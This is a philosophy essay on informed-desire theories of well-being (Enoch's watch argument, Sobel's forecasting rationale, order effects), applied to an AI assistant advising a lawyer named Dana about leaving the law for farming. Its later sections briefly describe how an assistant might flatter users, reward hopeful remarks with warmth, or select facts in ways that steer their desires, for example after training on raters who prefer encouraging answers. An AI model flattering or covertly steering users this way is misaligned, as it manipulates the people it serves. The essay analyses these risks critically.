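On the tracking reading, averaging is sensible. If each order distorts Dana's view of her good a little, and the distortions differ, many of them should cancel out, as errors do when we average several thermometer readings. They won't cancel if every order shares the same fault. For example, the vivid detail about digestion may distort the view of Gibbard's diner wherever it appears among the other facts.

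The average is much harder to justify on the grounding reading. Suppose half of the orders would leave Dana strongly in favour of the farm, at +0.8, and the other half strongly against it, at −0.8. The average is 0, which would make the farm neither good nor bad for her, but no order would leave her indifferent to it. If her good depends on what she would want when fully informed, it is strange to fix it by a number that matches none of those wants.

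Averaging also requires a measure of how strong her desires are, on a scale that stays the same from one order to the next. If all we have is her rankings, the result can be a circle. Suppose she could also teach law, and that the possible orders divide equally into three groups:

- A third of them lead her to rank the farm first, practising law second and teaching third.
- Another third lead to law, then teaching, then the farm.
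- The remaining third lead to teaching, then the farm, then law.

Dana then prefers the farm to law in two thirds of the orders, law to teaching in two thirds, and teaching to the farm in two thirds. So whichever option we call best for her, there is another that most of her informed selves prefer.

Some orders are plainly worse than others, which is a problem for counting them all equally. Dana would learn little from hearing the interest rate before she knew there was a loan. Wording raises a further problem, because the ways of describing a dozen facts don't form a definite list, as the orders do. We could add a hundred gloomy descriptions of the debts and let them outweigh the cheerful ones. To prevent this, a theorist would have to say which descriptions deserve to count, and Loeb said a causal account could not answer that question.

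### Keeping only what survives

A more cautious theorist could count a desire towards Dana's good only if she would have it regardless of the order in which she learned the facts. She would prefer either career to prison in any order, but her preference between the farm and the law might depend on the order.

Shemmer gives a case that supports something like this. A man's fully informed self goes through a religious conversion, which the information permits but doesn't require. The converted self wants the actual man to convert too. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the actual man to convert just because his informed self wants him to, and proposes that an informed self should give only advice it could in principle justify to the actual man or, failing that, to someone he has good reason to trust.

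Desires that depend on the order of the information seem to fail this test. Suppose Dana-Plus wants Dana to farm, but would have wanted her to stay in the law if she had thought about the debts last. Dana-Plus can't offer Dana the order of her own thoughts as a reason to farm. She can mention the lovely evenings, but a Dana-Plus who had learned the facts in the other order could mention the debts, and neither knows anything that the other doesn't. Shemmer argues, however, that even with his restriction the theory conflicts with ordinary intuitions about what is good for people.

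Requiring the same result from *every* order is also very strict. In the halfway model, the last fact always has at least as much influence as all the earlier ones put together. Suppose Dana learns 99 facts that pull her fully towards the farm and one that pulls her fully away from it. If the one against it comes last, she ends up very slightly against the farm. The theory therefore can't count the farm as good for her, even though 99 of the 100 facts pull her towards it. Gibbard's dinner example has the same problem, since the diner might still want to eat if the facts about digestion come at the beginning of the list, but not if they come at the end.

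A theorist could require only that all reasonable orders lead a person to want the same things. That helps if the unreasonable orders are those that stop her from understanding what she hears, such as giving her the interest rate before telling her about the loan. But the diner understands the facts about digestion wherever they come in the order.

The requirement can also be too lenient. If no fact weakens Dana's dread of life without a salary, the dread passes this test, just as it passed Brandt's.

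### Accepting that there may be no answer

When different orders of information lead a person to want different things, a theorist can give the earlier reply that a person's good is sometimes indeterminate. This reply fits well with counting only the desires that survive every order, and it needs no weights or common scale for desires.

Shemmer's requirement that an account of a person's well-being be determinate doesn't necessarily rule this out, because he also allows that more than one state of affairs could be part of someone's well-being and sees no reason to expect the theory to select between them. The farm and the law could both be good for Dana in this sense. The order-dependent theorist must also accept that the question of which is *better* may have no answer, which is a larger concession.

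Fumagalli's defence of informed preferences makes the concession seem less damaging. He argues that information and consistency both come in degrees, and that how much of each a person needs may vary with the choice she faces. On his view, satisfying preferences that are incompletely informed and partly inconsistent can still constitute welfare, so his theory doesn't have to provide a complete ranking of Dana's possible lives. It must still answer an objection from the economist Robert Sugden, whom Fumagalli cites, that people's informed preferences may themselves depend on context, in which case we may not be able to judge reliably from one of them how well off the person is.

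The usefulness of the resulting theory depends on how large the order effects are, which is a question for psychology. If each fact changes people's settled desires only slightly, the order will matter only when they want two options about equally, and a theory of the good can leave those cases open without much loss. If people were like the Dana who moves halfway, almost every question about their good would be open. The experiments with philosophers suggest something in between, since the effects were substantial but varied across judgements. On that evidence, accepting some indeterminacy seems the best of the three replies for those who hold the grounding reading, while those who hold the tracking reading can reasonably use an average as an estimate.

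Dana won't notice that the matter is indeterminate. She will hear the facts in one order and end up wanting, say, the farm, and this will probably feel like finding out what she wanted all along. She could test this preference by waiting a week and going through the same facts in reverse order. If it changes, she has learned that it was fragile, but she should be only a little reassured if it holds, because she can't hear the facts for the first time again. The defensive Dana of the earlier example would pass this test whichever fact she heard first.

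## Why should informed desires count for more than actual ones?

Suppose Dana wanted to stay in the law on Monday, but on Tuesday she went through the facts about the farm and now wants to farm. A full-information theorist gives more weight to the desire she has on Tuesday. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what justifies this. Someone who accepts the tracking reading can easily answer that the facts have brought Dana's desires closer to a good that doesn't depend on them. Enoch argued that someone who accepts the grounding reading has no equally good answer.

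### Enoch's watch

A person who wants to know the time can look at her watch, and she can make the watch more reliable by charging the battery or having the mechanism cleaned. These improvements make sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. Enoch then imagines that the time is whatever the watch shows. Even with a dying battery and slow hands, the watch would still be right, so nobody would have a reason to charge it.

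On the grounding reading, Dana's desires are like this second watch, because they make things good for her. But then a theorist has no clear reason to improve them with information. If he says that uninformed desires often get her good wrong, he assumes that there is something for them to get wrong, and so adopts the tracking reading.

Subjectivists therefore seem to have two unattractive options. They can rely on actual desires, which fits their idea that a person's own attitudes determine her good, but then they have to explain away the case of the woman who wants to drink from the glass of bleach. Or they can rely on informed desires, which give better verdicts, but then they can't say why those desires have authority. Other philosophers had made similar complaints, but Sobel considers Enoch's version the most fully developed and its conclusion the strongest.

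The problem is easy to miss because the "information" can include facts about what is good independently of anyone's desires. As *On the limits of idealized values* explains, an idealized person might want something only because one of the facts she learned was that it has objective value. Her desire would then match what is good for her, but it wouldn't be what makes it good. Fumagalli cites Sarch's related worry that we learn very little from a full-information theory if the information includes the true theory of welfare. On the grounding reading, then, the facts Dana learns can include the debts and the winters, but not the supposed fact that farming would be better for her.

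### Four ways to justify the idealization

Sobel describes four justifications that Enoch considered on the subjectivists' behalf. One is that informing our desires helps us track an independent truth, just as charging an ordinary watch helps us track the time. The grounding reading rules out this justification.

Another possible answer is that informed desires deserve authority because they give the right answers about what is good for people. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that they do, but points out that many other theories could give the same answers. For example, we could list everything that seems good for Dana and say that her good is whatever is on the list. The list would give the right answers without explaining them, so a theory needs more than right answers in its favour.

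Sobel doubts that either of these thoughts attracted philosophers to informed desires. Critics often complain that hardly anyone could know what a highly idealized person would want. Someone rigging a theory to produce answers they already had would surely have picked an idealization that was easier to consult. This is a good defence of the theorists' motives, but a sincerely held theory can still be unjustified.

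The philosopher David Lewis suggested looking at how people ordinarily justify their judgements. Someone unsure whether a thing would be good for her tries to imagine it more fully. People also trust their desires most where they know the options best, as with food they have often eaten. Enoch replies that ordinary people believe in an independent good, perhaps without noticing and perhaps mistakenly, and that they imagine things more fully because they think this helps them see whether the things are good. Their practice therefore treats informed desires as evidence of what is good. This seems true of Dana, who thinks she is finding something out when she goes through the farm's accounts.

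A subjectivist can accept all this and propose to revise the concept. On this view, people are confused when they assume an independent good, but we can keep most of what they say and do by taking it to be about informed desires. Enoch concedes that his arguments don't count against such a revision, although the theorist must still defend it on other grounds. He concludes only that probably no other version of the theory can justify its idealization. This is a large concession, since Brandt and Railton offered their accounts in this spirit and, according to Sobel, so did Lewis and the moral philosopher Bernard Williams.

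But the revision still needs a reason for favouring informed desires over, say, the desires a person has after a good night's sleep. If the revisionist answers that people already care about being informed, he has to explain why they should go on caring. On his own account, they care partly because they believe that being informed reveals an independent good, and he denies that there is one.

### Wanting the option as it really is

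Sobel's explanation is that information gives a person an accurate forecast of what an option would be like. Without one, her desire is in a sense for the option "as it is falsely imagined to be". He thinks most subjectivists had this explanation in mind. Suppose Dana wants a farm with long summer evenings and no debts, but no farm she could actually have is like that. Sobel's own example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible, so she couldn't have the marriage she looks forward to with him.

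The argument starts from the idea that Dana benefits from the farm only if the farm itself is what she wants. We then have to distinguish wanting the farm from wanting something she has mistaken for it. If her desire survives an accurate picture of the farm, or arises from one, it counts as wanting the farm. Sobel allows that, in the ordinary sense, the misinformed Dana also wants the farm. He thinks people draw his distinction when they get something and say they didn't *really* want it.

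He compares the idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have her cleanse her palate between flavours and make sure she is about equally hungry for each. They also vary the order, in case the toothpaste she used that morning spoils whichever flavour comes first. They can run the test double-blind, so that nobody, including its designer, can steer it towards a favourite. These precautions improve the test even though nobody has an opinion about which flavour *ought* to win. Their purpose is to establish a fact about what each flavour is like for her to eat.

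This is a good answer to the watch argument. A desire involves both a picture of its object and an attraction to it. The picture can be wrong in the way an ordinary watch can, because what February on the farm is like does not depend on how Dana imagines it. We can correct the picture for the same reason that we charge a battery, and then let the attraction change or stay the same.

The answer doesn't justify *full* information, however. Dana needs to know what the options would be like, and the number of fence posts on the farm is unlikely to help. Sobel notes that Lewis asked only for accurate powers of imagination, and Williams only for the absence of false beliefs. He also mentions a rationale, in the spirit of Hume, that would justify more information. Reason discovers what is true, but desires are neither true nor false, so a desire formed in the light of all the facts is as influenced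 by reason as a desire can be. Sobel sets this rationale aside because it seems further from what subjectivists have proposed.

His defence also creates a problem for full-information accounts. He says that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it can't guarantee a perfect forecast. But in 1994 he argued that it is hard to see how anyone could have such a forecast of all the lives open to her. So the better his answer to Enoch is, the more full-information accounts depend on solving that earlier problem.

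### Enoch's rejoinder

Enoch had also argued that actual desires should be the default. Railton wanted a person's good to suit her, and Williams wanted her reasons to be able to explain her actions. Enoch took both ideas to be about the person as she is. He concluded that a subjectivist who departs from the person's actual desires abandons what made subjectivism attractive.

Sobel replies that, for Williams, a reason only has to be *capable* of moving someone, because Williams wanted to allow that people can fail to be moved by reasons they have. Sobel adds that Enoch's default would give authority to every actual desire, including those the person disowns. A smoker who hates her craving would then have to count it towards her good, and Sobel is surely right that this is a strange way to keep her good from being alien to her.

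Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, where he again criticizes philosophers who hold that people's responses determine what is good or right but count only some of those responses. Sobel had predicted that the only reply left would be to show that accurate forecasting relies on a standard that isn't subjectivist.

Such a reply has some merit. A desire based on an accurate picture is better in one respect than a desire based on an inaccurate one. But we need a further argument to show that the better desire determines what is good for Dana. The natural argument is that Dana herself would rather have a life she wants as it really is than one she has misimagined. Most people share that preference, so the argument applies widely, but it bases the authority of her informed desires on something she actually wants.

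An anonymous referee raised another objection to Sobel, that the person tasting ice cream already wanted a flavour she would enjoy, so tasting may only help her learn how to get it. Sobel answers that Enoch can't use this objection, because Enoch also objects to theories that allow only information about means. But other critics can use it. Dana wants independence, money, her parents' happiness and interesting work, and she is trying to decide how much each of them matters, which is a kind of question a taste test doesn't have to settle.

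### Doing without the idealization

If information matters mainly because it shows people how to get what they already want, a subjectivist may not need informed desires at all. Donald Hubin took this view of reasons for action, relying on what people actually want for its own sake and using information only to work out how they can get it. If Dana moves to the farm and is disappointed, that suggests she never wanted farming for its own sake. Perhaps she wanted to feel as she did in those childhood summers. Mark Murphy argued in 1999 that the usual cases give no adequate reason to bring hypothetical desires into a theory of welfare, and Eden Lin defended a similar conclusion in *Why Subjectivists About Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019).

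Sobel concedes that Hubin's approach makes an account based on actual desires much more plausible and may give verdicts as good as those of an idealized one. Enoch asked why only desires for things in themselves should count. The answer seems fairly simple, since a woman who wants a glass only because she wants water loses nothing if someone hands her a different glass of water.

Heathwood, who also defends actual desires, holds that getting a thing is good for a person only if she still wants it when she gets it. If Dana no longer wants to farm by her first February there, her old desire does not make the farm good for her. This accounts for disappointment without appealing to what an informed Dana would want. It gives less guidance when the choice itself changes what she wants, since she might well be content with whichever life she chose.

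The desires of people who have grown used to hardship seem to give a strong reason for idealizing. A woman who grew up where girls did not go to school may not want an education, and her good may seem to depend on what she would want in better conditions. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that such cases count against idealization. He thinks it is a mistake to use ideal conditions to erase or replace her actual desires, and that a theory without ideal conditions can explain why her well-being should not be limited to satisfying those desires. One possible explanation is that she could come to want other things, and that a life in which she wanted and got them would contain more good for her. Her present desires would still count in the meantime.

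Dale Dorsey takes a position between these theories and Sobel's. He argues that both sides have overlooked that idealization can play different roles in a subjectivist theory. It could determine *whose* values matter, so that Dana's good depends on what an informed Dana would value, or it could help determine what Dana herself values now. Dorsey prefers the second role. On his view, something is good for Dana only if she actually values it, and she values it only if her favourable attitude would survive full consideration of what it is like. He also requires her attitudes to be minimally coherent, since it can be unclear what someone values if her attitudes conflict.

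The verdicts of these theories differ in three cases:

| | Wants the glass of bleach, thinking it is water | Has no desire for pineapple but would love it | Wants the farm, but would not if she knew about the winters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actual desires count | Good for her in one respect | Not good for her | Good for her in one respect |
| Only actual desires for things in themselves (Hubin) | Not good for her | Good for her only if it serves something she already wants, such as pleasant tastes | Good for her only if she wants farming for its own sake |
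| Dorsey | Not good for her | Not good for her yet | Not good for her |
| Sobel | Not good for her | Good for her | Not good for her |

Dorsey ties a person's good more closely to her than Sobel does, but his theory has the odd implication that pineapple isn't good for someone who would love it until she has started to care about it. His theory also still faces the problem of order dependence, because Dana's wish for the farm might survive full consideration in one order and not in another. There would then be no definite answer to what she values *now*, which is harder to accept than there being no definite answer to what an imaginary Dana would want.

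### How much information is enough?

Fumagalli defends informed preferences by asking for less information. He distinguishes three theories, each of which takes the satisfaction of certain preferences to constitute a person's welfare:

- The actual theory counts the preferences she happens to have.
- The informed theory counts the preferences she is able to form from accurate information and careful judgement about her options.
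- The ideal theory counts the preferences she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities.

Fumagalli regards the ideal theory as extreme and untenable and defends the informed one. Many of the objections he answers come from economists and philosophers of economics. Some say that theorists imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each muddled person, or that reconstructing that agent's preferences is not feasible. Others complain that the theory depends on questionable value judgements. Fumagalli quotes the economists McQuillin and Sugden, who call complete information and unlimited cognition "inescapably normative" concepts. If they are right, a theorist has to decide what is worth knowing before deciding who is informed.

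Requiring less than complete information makes the theory more realistic, since the actual Dana could meet its conditions by the end of spring, but it doesn't by itself answer Enoch's objection. If the amount she needs varies with the choice, as Fumagalli holds, something has to determine how much is enough. If the answer is "enough to bring her preferences into line with what is good for her", the theory again relies on a good that is independent of her preferences. Sobel's rationale gives a better answer, which is that Dana needs enough information to have an accurate picture of her options. Combining Fumagalli's position with Sobel's therefore seems the most promising way to keep the grounding reading.

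### How could anyone grade the assistant?

On the tracking reading, which Enoch's watch illustrates, some things are in fact good for Dana, and her assistant has done well if it has brought her desires closer to them. A hedonist could in principle test this by following a few thousand people who asked about leaving their careers and comparing their enjoyment of life with that of similar people who got different advice. Someone who thinks friendship is good in itself would measure different things. The two might never agree on how well the assistant did, but each believes there is a correct answer.

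On the grounding reading, some faults are still easy to identify. If the assistant falsely tells Dana that the farm has no debts, it has made her less informed. It has also failed her if its dozen facts leave her wanting the farm when she would prefer the law after any full and accurate presentation. It is harder to find fault when two assistants give her all the facts in different orders, and she would choose the law after hearing the first but the farm after the second. If whatever she wants when fully informed is good for her, neither assistant has led her astray, because there is no independent result to grade them against.

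A theorist could supply a standard by limiting which ways of presenting the information count. A lottery has no correct winner before the draw, but someone can still rig it by breaking the rules for a fair draw. Similarly, if there were rules for presenting information fairly, we could fault an assistant for breaking them without knowing what Dana should want. The theorist would still have to justify the rules, and Loeb doubted that a purely causal account could do so.

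The company that runs the assistant can't solve this problem by asking Dana afterwards whether the advice was good, because she will judge it partly by the desires that the conversation has just given her. She might approve of the first assistant for helping her see that she belongs in the law, and of the second for helping her see that she belongs on the farm.

Sobel's rationale provides at least one rule that does not depend on a view about Dana's good. The assistant should forecast accurately what each option would be like. We could test whether it does. Suppose it tells Dana that there is a 70 per cent chance she will find the winter work tedious. If she moves, she will know by the end of February. One person's answer shows very little, but if 100 people move after getting the same forecast, about 70 should report that the work was tedious. If 90 do, the assistant has been making farm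 life sound better than it is. Since nobody lives both lives, we would also need similar forecasts and reports from people who stayed in the law, but we would not have to decide whether tedium is bad for anyone.

An assistant could pass this test without knowing anything about Dana. If 70 per cent of all lawyers who take up farming find the winters tedious, it can give everyone a 70 per cent chance and be right on average, even though Dana would love the work. A better test would also measure how well forecasts distinguish the people who will find the winters tedious from those who won't.

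Even then, the test would assess only the forecasts the assistant chose to make. One assistant might tell Dana about tedium, cold and loneliness, and another about independence, summer evenings and seeing more of her parents. Both could be accurate on every point and still leave her wanting different lives. The same could happen if both mentioned tedium but one described a 70 per cent chance of being bored and the other a 30 per cent chance of not being bored. If neither mentioned that she could teach law instead, the omission wouldn't lower either one's score. The test also doesn't show how much weight Dana should give to boredom against independence. On the grounding reading, the only correct weight is the one she would give them when informed.

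The assistant can also help make its own forecasts accurate. If it tells Dana that she will come to love the early mornings, she may look for things to love about them and, by her third winter, have found some. The forecast would then be accurate, but a gloomier one might also have come true if the assistant had made it instead.

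## What does an AI decide when it selects and orders the information?

When Dana asks her assistant what she should know before leaving the law, no answer of readable length can contain everything that bears on her question. The assistant has to pick out the relevant facts, and then the few of them that she will have the patience to read. It has to put those in some order, find words for them and stop somewhere. (An AI system may not deliberate about any of this. To say that it chose a fact means only that the fact is in the answer and that a different answer might have lacked it.)

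The assistant also has to work out what Dana is choosing between. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, give the example of a user who asks an AI for the most interesting paper on political polarization in the economics literature. The AI interprets "economics literature" more broadly than the user does and recommends an article from a political science journal. Dana's assistant could make the opposite mistake and assume that she has only two options, when she could also teach law or hire someone to run the farm. If it recommends the farm, she can't tell whether it ranked teaching below farming or never considered teaching. Kops and Tsakas prove that when an advisor may misread the options, its recommendations are in general compatible with several rankings. Every recommendation Dana receives could therefore match her own preferences even if the assistant's ranking differs from hers.

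### Room for four facts

Suppose that exactly ten facts are relevant to Dana's decision, five on each side, and that she will read four of them.

| For the farm | For the city |
|---|---|
| The summer evenings are as lovely as she remembers | The debts are large |
| She would see much more of her parents | The winter work is cold and repetitive |
| She would be her own boss | Returning to the law after five years would be hard |
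| A neighbour with similar land made a profit last year | Her firm is hinting at a partnership |
| She could live in the farmhouse without paying rent | Nearly all her friends live in the city |

An assistant that chooses four of ten facts and puts them in order can give 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 different answers, all of them true, without changing how any fact is worded.

The halfway rule from the earlier illustration, on which each fact moves Dana's desire halfway towards its pull, gives an idea of what could depend on this choice. Let every fact for the farm have a pull of +1 and every fact for the city a pull of −1. Starting from 0, four farm facts take her to +0.5, +0.75, +0.875 and finally about +0.94. Other answers leave her elsewhere:

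| Facts shown, in order | Where her desire ends |
|---|---|
| Farm, farm, farm, farm | +0.94 |
| City, city, farm, farm | +0.56 |
| City, city, city, farm | +0.06 |
| Farm, farm, city, city | −0.56 |
| City, city, city, city | −0.94 |

Under this rule, the last fact outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so it always determines which side of 0 she ends on. Of the 5,040 answers, 2,400 contain two facts from each side, and even the closest of these leave her about 0.19 above or below 0. An assistant that gave both sides equal space would still have tipped her towards one of them.

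The rule probably exaggerates the influence of the latest fact. If Dana's desire were instead the average of the pulls, the order of the facts would make no difference, and any answer with two facts from each side would leave her at 0. The selection could still sway her, because four farm facts would take her to +1, although all ten facts would leave her at 0.

Even "two from each side" depends on how the assistant counts facts. The table lists the debts as one fact, but the assistant could count the size of the loan, the interest rate and the repayment date as three. In real life, the facts would also differ in how much they mattered to Dana, and two from each side would not make an answer balanced if the debts mattered to her twice as much as the rent.

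Real people are presumably harder to influence than this. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, warns against assuming that rewording can change every choice. He notes that researchers find it hard to establish large, systematic framing effects, that some of these effects shrink with experience, and that for many choices a wide range of equivalent descriptions leads to roughly the same results on average. So many of the 5,040 answers might affect the real Dana in about the same way. But Koralus is writing about different descriptions of the same choice, and an answer that leaves out the debts differs from one that includes them in content, not just in wording.

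### The circle in judging relevance

The ten facts were given in advance, but in practice the assistant has to find them among thousands. To judge that the difficulty of returning to the law matters more to Dana than the colour of the barn, it needs some idea of what she cares about and how much. But she is going through the facts partly to find out how much she cares about money, independence and her parents' happiness. The assistant therefore has to select the facts using a view of what matters to her, which her reflection on those facts was supposed to provide.

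Suppose the assistant selects facts by what she says she cares about. She mentions money, so it gives her the financial accounts, and she never reads that the nearest people her own age live forty minutes away. Her actual desires then determine which facts she can use to correct them. The assistant could instead go by what has mattered to other lawyers who took up farming, which is somewhat sensible but assumes that she is like them. Or it could rely on the sense of importance it acquired in training, in which case somebody else's values shape the selection from the start.

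Brandt's causal test of relevance was meant to avoid such judgements. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper calls the test circular because information is relevant if it changes what we want, and if it is relevant it will change what we want. An assistant using the test also can't find out which facts would affect Dana without showing them to her, and by then they have had their effect. It could try to predict the effects and put the most powerful facts first, but a salesman would choose them the same way. The photograph of her father breaking the ice would come near the top of the list whether the assistant was trying to inform Dana or to keep her in the city.

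The circle is less of a problem for some facts than for others. If the farm is about to go bankrupt, Dana needs to know that on almost any view of what matters to her. An assistant can also start with a rough idea of her concerns, show her a few facts, and revise the idea based on how she responds. If it mentions the distance to the nearest town, for example, her response may show both of them that she minds being alone more than she had said.

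This works well when some early fact brings out the missing concern. But each round of facts also influences the concerns that guide the next. If the conversation opens with the debts, Dana's next question will probably be about interest rates, and after an hour the assistant will have good evidence that she cares about money. Koralus makes a related point about the long run. People partly discover their values by making decisions, so AI systems that take part in a very wide range of those decisions could shape the standards by which people judge their options, including whether to keep using the systems.

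Deciding when to stop raises the same difficulty. Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, much as Rawls did about plans of life, that searching takes time and effort, so it can be rational to choose from an AI's short list even if a better option exists elsewhere. Villiger admits that people usually don't know what they would find if they kept searching. Dana knows even less, because the assistant did the searching and its neat four-paragraph answer looks finished. The assistant may have some information about what it left out, but it can't judge what a fifth paragraph would be worth to her without a view of how much she cares about its contents.

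### An assistant under Brandt's conditions

An ordinary AI assistant would also have trouble avoiding the four influences that Sennett lists as excluded by Brandt: prestige, evaluative language, extrinsic rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings.

The AI has no way of life for Dana to envy, so it lacks the senior partner's kind of prestige. But it can discuss farm finance, employment law and sheep diseases in the same assured tone. She may come to hear that assurance in its remarks about what makes a life worthwhile too, as though they rested on the same kind of knowledge as its statements about interest rates.

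Evaluative language is harder to avoid. An answer to Dana's question might easily describe farming as "rewarding", a salary as "secure" and her decision to leave the firm as "brave". She could ask for facts alone, but many useful words both describe and evaluate. The assistant could replace "isolated" with the distance to the nearest neighbour, the number of buses a day and the hours she would spend working by herself. That would be more neutral, but it would leave less room for other facts.

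An assistant can reward Dana with praise, though it can't offer her a bonus. Suppose it calls her questions thoughtful and becomes noticeably warmer whenever she mentions her parents. She learns nothing about farming from this. Brandt was presumably thinking of larger rewards, but a little warmth after every hopeful remark about the farm, over several weeks, is close to the conditioning that he thought produced mistaken desires. A soothing reply at the end of a bad day may also come close to the relaxation he excluded, though it might help her to think.

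Developers could build an assistant that met all four conditions. It would give Dana a plain list of facts, without adjectives, compliments or comfort. All four facts could still favour the farm, and under the halfway rule they would still take her to +0.94. Brandt didn't need a condition against selective information because his procedure already required all the available relevant facts. An assistant that can give only four facts can't follow that procedure, and its values, or those of its makers, can affect which facts it chooses even if no sentence expresses them.

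### When a kind advisor leaves things out

In a sense, standard economics supports the view that the assistant should tell Dana everything it can. A person who uses information well is never worse off for having more of it, since she can always choose as she would have without it.

*Disclosure to a Psychological Audience* (Lipnowski and Mathevet, 2015) shows that this can fail when information affects how people feel as well as what they do. It gives the example of a speaker who could find out, just before his talk, whether his slides contain embarrassing typos. Without a computer he would rather not know, because he can't correct them and the knowledge will distract him. He would want to know if he had a computer, although he dislikes such news just as much. Lipnowski and Mathevet call a person psychologically averse to information if he dislikes it for its own sake, and behaviourally averse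 if he would still rather not have it after taking its usefulness into account.

One of their formulas shows where the line falls. Suppose Dana is sure to take the farm, and *v* is her probability that it will fail within ten years. She has to decide how far to prepare for failure, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let her loss be the square of the distance between her preparation and the truth, which is 1 if the farm fails and 0 if it doesn't. Her best choice is to prepare to degree *v*, and her expected loss is then *v*(1 − *v*). Now suppose that she finds uncertainty comforting, and that *k* measures how much. Her well-being is

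*k* × *v*(1 − *v*) − *v*(1 − *v*) = (*k* − 1) × *v*(1 − *v*)

If *v* and *k* are both 1/2, she expects a well-being of −1/8 without further information. Someone who knew the truth could bring *v* to 0 or 1, which would raise her well-being to 0. An advisor who cares about her should therefore tell her, even though she will dislike hearing it. If *k* is 2 instead, she expects +1/4 without the information and 0 with it, so a kind advisor should say nothing.

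Some policies fall between telling everything and telling nothing. Lipnowski and Mathevet describe a patient who likes good news about his health but would rather not hear bad news when no useful treatment exists. A doctor can't spare him by reporting only good news, because he would infer bad news from her silence. The best policy in their model is to recommend no treatment only when he is healthy, but sometimes to recommend drastic measures, such as never smoking again, even when he is healthy. A recommendation to stop smoking then doesn't prove that he is ill. The patient in the model knows the doctor's policy in advance and interprets what she says accordingly, so this isn't quite deception. Few users know as much about what their AI assistant leaves out.

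For people who are psychologically averse to information but need it to choose well, the two economists prove that an advisor can do as well as possible by only recommending an action. That suits a patient who wants to get better and leaves the means to his doctor, but it suits Dana much less. She is trying to find out what she wants, and "take the farm" gives her nothing with which to form an informed desire.

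The results on temptation have a similar limit, because the model assumes that the person's preferences, including her temptations, are already known. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018) conclude, in the published version of the paper, that someone who finds it unpleasant to resist temptation "should not know what he is missing". If Dana had settled on the farm and merely found city salaries tempting, a considerate assistant might stop mentioning them. But before she decides, nobody can say whether the salary is a temptation or part of what is good for her.

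A more ordinary reason to leave information out is that people have limited attention. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) reviews laws that require companies to publish information, and lists limited attention among the psychological factors that can radically change economists' predictions about such laws. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a well-meaning advisor whose listener finds information tiring to process. Full information is always best in this model if the decision involves a single issue, but if it involves several, the advisor can sometimes help the listener choose better by withholding information about one issue so that she attends to another.

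Dana's decision involves at least ten issues. Four well-chosen facts would have served her better than a complete report with the debts buried on the ninth page, so brevity is not a fault in itself. But holding things back can turn into distortion. In related work by Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), a teacher who wants a student to concentrate on what matters may do best to present some settled questions as uncertain, or to stress only one side of an uncertain question. An assistant that followed this advice might be deliberately vague about the barn roof to make Dana think about the loan.

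None of this counts against defining Dana's good by full information. On an ideal advisor account, Dana-Plus has all the facts, and she may well want Dana to remain ignorant of some of them. Railton's Lonnie did fine without learning that he was dehydrated. But the economists' advisor is assumed to be kind and to know exactly what would make the listener better off. To know that about Dana, her assistant would need to have solved her problem before choosing what to tell her.

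### Friends, books and search engines

Someone could fairly say that advice has always involved selecting and ordering information. Dana's mother will dwell on the summer evenings, a book about leaving the city will leave out the people who went back, and a search engine puts some pages at the top and others where few people look. Koralus discusses a general form of this argument from Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar known for defending "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options. Sunstein holds that people always choose in some setting that influences them, even if the influence is only a full moon, so it is pointless to object to such influence in general.

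Koralus replies that one could equally call the uncharted Amazon garden architecture and conclude that gardening is inevitable. Everybody who informs Dana will select something, but who does it and how can still matter. Villiger likens talking a decision over with an AI system to talking with a friend or a coach, and in many ways the comparison holds. The conversation prompts Dana to think, and the insights she reaches may be entirely her own. But some differences in degree seem important when taken together.

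A book gives every reader the same facts in the same order, whereas an assistant can adapt what it says to Dana's bad afternoon. Her mother can do that too, but she doesn't do it for a million other people at the same time. Koralus worries about what happens to public criticism when advice is both personal and centrally controlled. People who all see the same warning label can compare their reactions and complain about it, but if everyone gets a different answer, they have no common experience to discuss. Two lawyers who had read the same bad book about farming could work out together what was wrong with it. If they had consulted an assistant instead, they might find that it had told them different things.

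A system that adapts to a person may also change that person. Villiger draws on the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's point that a program that predicts people's preferences can become more accurate either because its predictions improve or because the preferences shift to match them. A viewer who only moderately likes the films a streaming service recommends may come to like that kind of film more after watching enough of them, and the recommendations will then look well chosen. This resembles Lang's interference problem, except that the viewer doesn't have to accept any description of herself.

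The number of people who rely on one source matters too. Dana's mother favours the farm and the senior partner favours the firm, and across a country the prejudices of mothers and partners probably offset one another to some extent, but a single assistant's habits would not be offset in this way. If the 1.2 million people a week imagined earlier all asked about choices like Dana's, and a tendency to end on the risks changed the minds of one in a hundred, 12,000 people a week would stay where they were because of it. A bestseller or a dominant search engine can reach as many people, but its readers usually see an author's name or a page of competing links. Asking a second assistant may help less than one would hope, since Koralus notes that systems trained on the same data can be very highly correlated. He adds that outsiders can exploit this, and that agencies already sell companies help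 with appearing in ChatGPT's responses.

Developers also train many assistants partly on people's judgements of their answers. Raters compare two answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If raters tend to prefer encouraging answers, the assistant will mention the summer evenings more often than the debts, although nobody decided that it should. Raters may value frankness instead, but someone who rates an answer as soon as she has read it doesn't know what February was like. Dana's friends want her approval too, and may flatter her to get it, but they will still be her friends in February and have some reason to care how it goes.

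Market pressure could work in the same direction. Koralus asks who would buy an AI agent that confronted its owner with gruesome warnings she disliked. His point is that many personalized nudges make sense only if someone other than the user controls the system, but his question also suggests that an assistant that keeps bringing up the debts may lose customers to one that doesn't. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants for its assistant, Anthropic says that it wants Claude to be genuinely helpful and that Claude is central to its commercial success. Publishers also have to sell books, so the commercial motive isn't new, and customers may well prefer a helpful assistant.

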